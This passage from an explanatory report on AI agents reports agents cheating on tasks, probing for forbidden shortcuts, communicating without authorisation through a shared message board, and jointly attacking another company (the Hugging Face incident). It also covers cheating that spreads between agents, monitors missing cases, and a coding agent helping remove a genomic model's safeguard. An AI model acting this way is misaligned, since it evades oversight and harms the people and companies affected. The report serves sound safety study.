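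The margins of error are wide. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank means little, but margins of this size can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private ones to AI developers. It keeps the scenarios secret so that they stay out of training data, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether each case should count as cheating.

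### Whether more capable agents misbehave more

Gray Swan's results do not show a simple relationship between how capable an agent is and how often it cheats. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available and have some of the lowest cheating rates, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, both cheated in more than half of their runs.

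OpenAI's investigation suggests the opposite. During one of the training runs for the model that led the Hugging Face attack, the model probed its environment for forbidden shortcuts more and more often, and its most serious kinds of unauthorised communication increased sharply. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join the message board. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning for reasoning made models game their tasks more.

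These findings are compatible if training on long tasks tends to increase cheating and developers can counteract it. OpenAI and Anthropic may have put more work into counteracting it than their competitors. The published rates cannot confirm that explanation, because the models differ in many other ways.

Other evidence more clearly separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym, first with the plain instructions used in research and then with the scaffold and instructions it gives to customers. With the customer set-up, the rate could be more than a hundred times lower. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so the difference came from the set-up, not from a loss of skill.

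Other agents can change an agent's behaviour just as much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 per cent of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

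Vaid's results help explain the spread of the Hugging Face attack. They also limit what a buyer can conclude from a low score in Gray Swan's table, because an agent that behaves well when tested alone may behave very differently among hundreds of others.

Cheating rates also don't measure how much damage each act does. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its own evaluations and treats its counts as minimums because its automatic monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that the consequences could grow even if the rate stays constant, since more capable models could find methods that do more harm and are harder to detect. If a new model cheats a third as often as the old one but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage per task is more than three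 times as high. The number of tasks matters too, since at a rate of 0.8 per cent, a company that gives its agents a million tasks a day would have 8,000 cases of cheating daily.

### How long a claim of weakness lasts

The early agents were harmless mainly because they were incompetent, and METR's figures allow a rough estimate of how quickly such protection disappears. If horizons double every 129 days, an agent with horizon h reaches even odds on a task that takes an expert T hours after

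129 × log₂(T / h) days

Suppose a developer calls an agent with a 12-hour horizon safe because a certain kind of cyberattack would take an expert 160 hours. The formula gives about 480 days, or 16 months, until agents reach a 160-hour horizon. This overstates the safety margin because, with b equal to 1 in the earlier curve, the current agent already has a 7 per cent chance of success, and an attacker who can launch it many times may need to succeed only once. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues and applies to cyberattacks, so the true date could be earlier or later.

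Even specialists have trouble predicting the date. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, published forecasts of AI progress for the year. A month later, Cotra wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the software engineering forecasts "already feel much too conservative".

A developer who relies on an agent's weakness to claim that it is safe should therefore give that claim an expiry date and test the agent again well before then. Once the agent is strong, the developer instead needs evidence of how it behaves in conditions like those in which people will use it. For many companies, these will include impossible tasks, long runs and contact with other agents, which OpenAI had not prepared for in July.

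## Joining systems: a tool, a general model and an action loop together

A general agent does not have to be good at every step of a task, because it can call a specialised program for the steps it does badly. The combined system can have a mix of generality, capability and agency that none of its parts has, so a profile of these three properties should describe the whole system that people run.

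### A search for a drug candidate

Suppose a chemist wants a molecule that blocks an enzyme involved in gout. The chemist has a binding model, a narrow program that estimates how tightly a molecule attaches to a protein. The chemist also has a general language model and a scaffold that runs the same kind of cycle as Auto-GPT. Together they repeat four steps:

1. The language model reads papers about the enzyme and proposes a batch of molecules.
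2. The scaffold sends each molecule to the binding model, which returns a score.
3. The language model compares the scores, drops molecules that would be hard to make and decides what to change.
4. The scaffold saves the results and asks for another batch, until enough molecules reach the score the chemist asked for.

| | Generality | Skill at predicting binding | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding model | Very low | Expert | None |
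| Language model answering one prompt | High | Poor | Little |
| Scaffold without a model | None | None | None |
| All three together | High | Expert | Considerable |

The binding model narrows down the molecules the chemist has to test. As an invented example, suppose that one in 500 of the language model's proposals would work, and that the binding model passes 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 5,000 proposals, ten would work. The binding model passes nine of them and about 100 others, so the chemist has about 109 molecules to test, of which about one in 12 works. The language model supplies the molecules for the binding model to score, and the scaffold saves the chemist from copying all 5,000 from one program to the other.

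The combined system also inherits the weaknesses of its parts. If the binding model overrates a certain kind of molecule, the search will produce more and more of that kind, just as AlphaEvolve's candidates exploited faults in their evaluators. Permissions also affect what the system can do. If the chemist gives the scaffold an account with a chemical supplier, the system can spend money and have goods delivered, although none of its three parts has changed.

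Systems of this kind exist. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black of the research organisation GovAI cite a 2025 example in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (April 2026). Swanson and colleagues had language-model agents build a workflow from biological models and use it to design working nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins.

### RAND's test of agents with biological tools

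The gout example assumes that a language model can choose the right tool and run it properly. In a RAND study published in June 2026, Lee and colleagues tested this with seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and three Chinese models with openly available weights.

The first part of the test was about choosing a tool. Of its 61 questions, 32 asked which program would suit a general function, such as generating protein structures. The other 29 described a specific project with some potential for harm. The researchers asked each question with and without a list of 53 tools, and ran all the questions three times per model. The agents could search the web.

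Six of the seven models scored above 80 per cent on the general questions with a list. A random guess would be right about 2 per cent of the time on a question with one correct answer. Many scores on the project questions were between 30 and 70 per cent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets covered different tasks, so the drop does not isolate the effect of adding a project.

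In the second part, agents had to operate two biological programs without human help. One task was to redesign green fluorescent protein, a harmless protein that makes some jellyfish glow. An agent succeeded if it ran the design program correctly and met a few simple requirements. Nobody made the proteins or checked whether they would work.

Most agents could complete the tasks, but not every time. Many failed attempts followed a sensible plan until a single mistake, often in handling data. Agents also did not always use the tool they were connected to. In some attempts, Grok 4.3 wrongly concluded that the computer could not run the protein model, then usually produced a "demonstration" that never used it. In those runs, the combined system was still broad and could still act, but it had no expert skill.

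Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail they put in the instructions. More detail helped with the fluorescent protein but not reliably elsewhere, and on one task the agents did worse with it. So even someone who knows a lot of biology may not know what to tell an agent.

The test probably understates what a person and an agent could do together, because a user watching the run could correct many of the agent's mistakes. Stronger models have also come out since. But the researchers installed the programs in advance, so the agents skipped a step that can be difficult. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused some tasks so often that the researchers could not properly measure their ability.

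RAND had no human scores for comparison, but SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* provides them for a different set of laboratory-related computer tasks. Leading models consistently matched or beat biologists with PhDs on tasks that followed a well-documented procedure, and had mixed results on those that called for creativity. They could not carry out the whole process by themselves.

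### What the combination adds to the risk

People who worry about AI and biology used to separate two dangers. Language models might give novices knowledge they lacked, and specialised tools might help experts design something worse. Righetti and colleagues argue that agents make this division less clear, because they can operate the specialised tools for a novice and run far more designs for an expert. They add that agents can modify biological models or help build new ones.

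Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used the coding agent Claude Code to try to undo a safeguard in an open genomic model. Lukosiute partly succeeded in one weekend, and the agent never refused. An expert had needed several weeks for similar work, but this comparison overstates the agent's advantage because the agent could use code that another team had since published. The modified model's improvement on data it had not seen was not statistically significant, and the researchers consider the actual risk from it low. The case is stronger evidence that such safeguards are fragile than that the danger has increased.

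The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (July 2026) concludes that agents and biological tools may together create risks that neither presents to the same degree alone. It recommends testing them in combination and warns that safeguards built into a biological tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

The brief draws on conversations with experts and cites both the RAND test and the GovAI paper, so it does not independently confirm either. Its conclusion is still plausible, because a protein tool is hard for a novice to use and a language model lacks the tool's specialised skill, so each supplies what the other lacks. But nobody has measured how much more harm a person could do with the combination than with the separate parts, and RAND's test was not designed to measure this.

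Joining a language model to a protein model can also add a safeguard, because the language model can refuse a request that the protein model would process. RAND recorded many such refusals, although the openly available models refused much less often. A single request may reveal little, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends monitoring an agent's tool calls, code and data access together.

### The case for bounded parts

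In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argues that AI can become as general as anyone wants without a single general agent. In his model, called comprehensive AI services, many systems each do a limited job, and some of them coordinate the others or develop new ones. A self-driving car with a voice interface already combines separate parts for vision, planning and speech. Drexler expects the same method to extend to work as broad as medical research.

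Other writers had worried that an AI told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give an AI "cure cancer" as a single task. Medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, reviewing proposals and allocating money, and different systems could do different jobs. Independent systems could check one another's work. Law and professional rules already require human oversight of experiments on patients, so Drexler treats this oversight as part of the work rather than a delay.

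Drexler also responds to the worry that competition will force people to give up control. Speed matters in tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, and people will let machines make those. Strategic decisions usually allow more time. If a system can make an excellent decision, it can also offer a person several excellent options, so the person gives up little by keeping the final choice.

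Aguirre takes a similar view in *Keep The Future Human* but sets stricter conditions. No component should come close to AGI, people should make the key decisions, and components should communicate in ways people can understand, even if that is less efficient. If a system acts by itself, its developers should state a numerical probability of failure and justify it. Aguirre hopes that mathematical proof can eventually supply such guarantees, but notes that it now works only for quite short programs and simple properties.

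Drexler accepts that there is "no bright line" between safe services and dangerous agents, that connected services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people could deliberately use the services to build dangerous agents. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he describes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated". Aguirre admits that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

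### The case that competition adds agency

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which only advise people will lose to systems that act. The economic part of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the time taken by the part that improves, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a round of the gout search takes ten hours of computing and two hours of review by the chemist. If computing becomes ten times faster, the round takes three hours instead of 12, so it is four times faster overall. The review now takes two thirds of the time, and its share grows as computing gets faster. A competitor who drops the review finishes in one hour.

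Human review can also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a program, the human partners at first chose most of the moves. As the programs improved, players increasingly lost games through their own mistakes, and their role shrank to mainly preparing openings. Gwern expects review to lose its value in other fields too, as reviewers lose the skill to check what they approve.

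Gwern also argues, more unusually, that agency makes a system more intelligent because the system can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find which of 1,000 possible concentrations of a drug is the one at which the drug stops dissolving. If it chooses its own tests, it can try the middle concentration, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about ten tests. Reaching similar precision with randomly picked concentrations takes on the order of 1,000 tests. Gwern also points to AlphaGo, which learned to predict human moves but became superhuman only after it played against itself.

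Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always match a tool, since it can choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof is about the best possible agent with enough data to learn when not to act, so it doesn't establish whether the agents people can build at a given time are better or safer than tools. In the 2023 GAIA results, for example, GPT-4 scored about three times as high when a person chose its tools as it did inside Auto-GPT.

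### How the arguments compare with the evidence

Gwern's prediction about what people would build has held up well. Developers connected language models to action loops as soon as the models were good enough, and they now train those models on long tasks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that developers do this because users want agents and companies profit from them.

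The claim that agency produces intelligence has weaker support. In the tests by Qin and colleagues, one base model, trained mainly to predict text, solved 38 per cent of software problems. Post-training, which probably included practice at acting, raised this to 74 per cent. Much of a modern agent's knowledge comes from learning to predict text, and practice at acting helps it use that knowledge.

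AlphaEvolve is good evidence for Drexler's and Aguirre's arguments, since it has beaten long-standing records while people choose what it optimises. But it works only on problems whose solutions software can score, so it does not show that bounded parts can do everything a general agent can.

Drug discovery also supports Drexler's view, for now. If each round includes two weeks of laboratory tests, the chemist's two hours are about 0.6 per cent of the total, and a company gains almost nothing by removing the chemist. If automated laboratories cut the tests to a day, the chemist's share rises to about 7 per cent. Gwern's economic argument is therefore strongest where every step except the human's is fast, as in share trading and software. It will apply to more fields as physical work speeds up.

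The Hugging Face attack is the hardest case for Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions. OpenAI's staff let their agents make many small technical decisions, which added up to an attack on another company. The staff never gave the agents authority to decide whether to attack. The agents had also connected themselves to each other by using a shared software service as a message board. This is close to the unintended behaviour of connected services that Drexler warned about, although Drexler recommends narrow services and these were general agents.

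Bounded parts can therefore produce broad ability under human control, but someone has to maintain the boundaries because competition tends to remove them. Aguirre accepts this and wants legal limits on computing power to make modular systems the practical choice, since they may take more engineering work than one large model. Drexler relies more on the hope that senior decision-makers will want to keep their authority. They may well want to, but they can still lose control of a result even if they keep the right to decide.

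### When an assessment expires

AlphaFold is not an agent, even after someone connects it to a language model and a scaffold. But once it is connected, that fact no longer supports a conclusion about the safety of the whole system people are running. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly attribute the concern about autonomous systems to a combination of properties, such as working across domains, using outside tools and carrying out long sequences of actions. They add that the list is not a universal test, since people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy.

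An assessment therefore has to describe the whole system: which model and tools it includes, what information it can retain, what it can spend or change, which other agents it can contact and who approves its actions. A new connection should prompt a new assessment even if every component is unchanged. The result may be better or worse. OpenAI's customer set-up, for example, made the same model much less likely to attack outside systems.

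Nobody can test every combination. The RAND and CLTR index found 1,131 biological tools. Pairing each tool with each of the seven models in RAND's agent test gives 7,917 combinations, and pairing the tools with each other gives 639,015. Assessors could instead group tools by what they do and test each group with the strongest agent available. If anyone can download a tool, assessors should assume that somebody will eventually connect it to a better agent, because its developer cannot prevent that.

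### What keeps systems apart

Some barriers to joining systems are technical. Agents still make mistakes in long runs and mishandle data from several sources. The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* (2026) adds that they struggle with hands-on laboratory skills, ambiguous physical results and open-ended troubleshooting. These barriers protect people only until the technology improves, and the rapid growth in agents' abilities since 2023 suggests that the purely digital barriers will not last long.

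A shortage of data may last longer. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public collection of protein structures it learned from took decades and about $12 billion to build. Three graduate students built Boltz-1, an open model as accurate as AlphaFold 3, in four months. Coding agents can make that kind of engineering faster, but they can't supply measurements nobody has made. Righetti and colleagues are uncertain how far the shortage of data limits harmful uses, since some narrow tasks may need little data.

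Other barriers limit access. A company can keep a model on its own servers, check who its users are and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Governments can restrict the most sensitive new datasets and require DNA suppliers to screen orders. These barriers can hold even when agents become very capable, but only while someone enforces them. Righetti and colleagues favour controls on physical materials and data partly because these are harder for coding agents to get around than filters inside a model.

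The remaining barriers to joining these systems are habits. Many biological tools have no convenient interface, so most people have never connected one to a language model. A coding agent can often write the missing software, and once one person shares it, everyone else can use it. Human approval is also only a habit where the software works without it, as Auto-GPT did in continuous mode. A developer may argue that nobody uses a tool as part of an agent, but a single user can change that in an afternoon.
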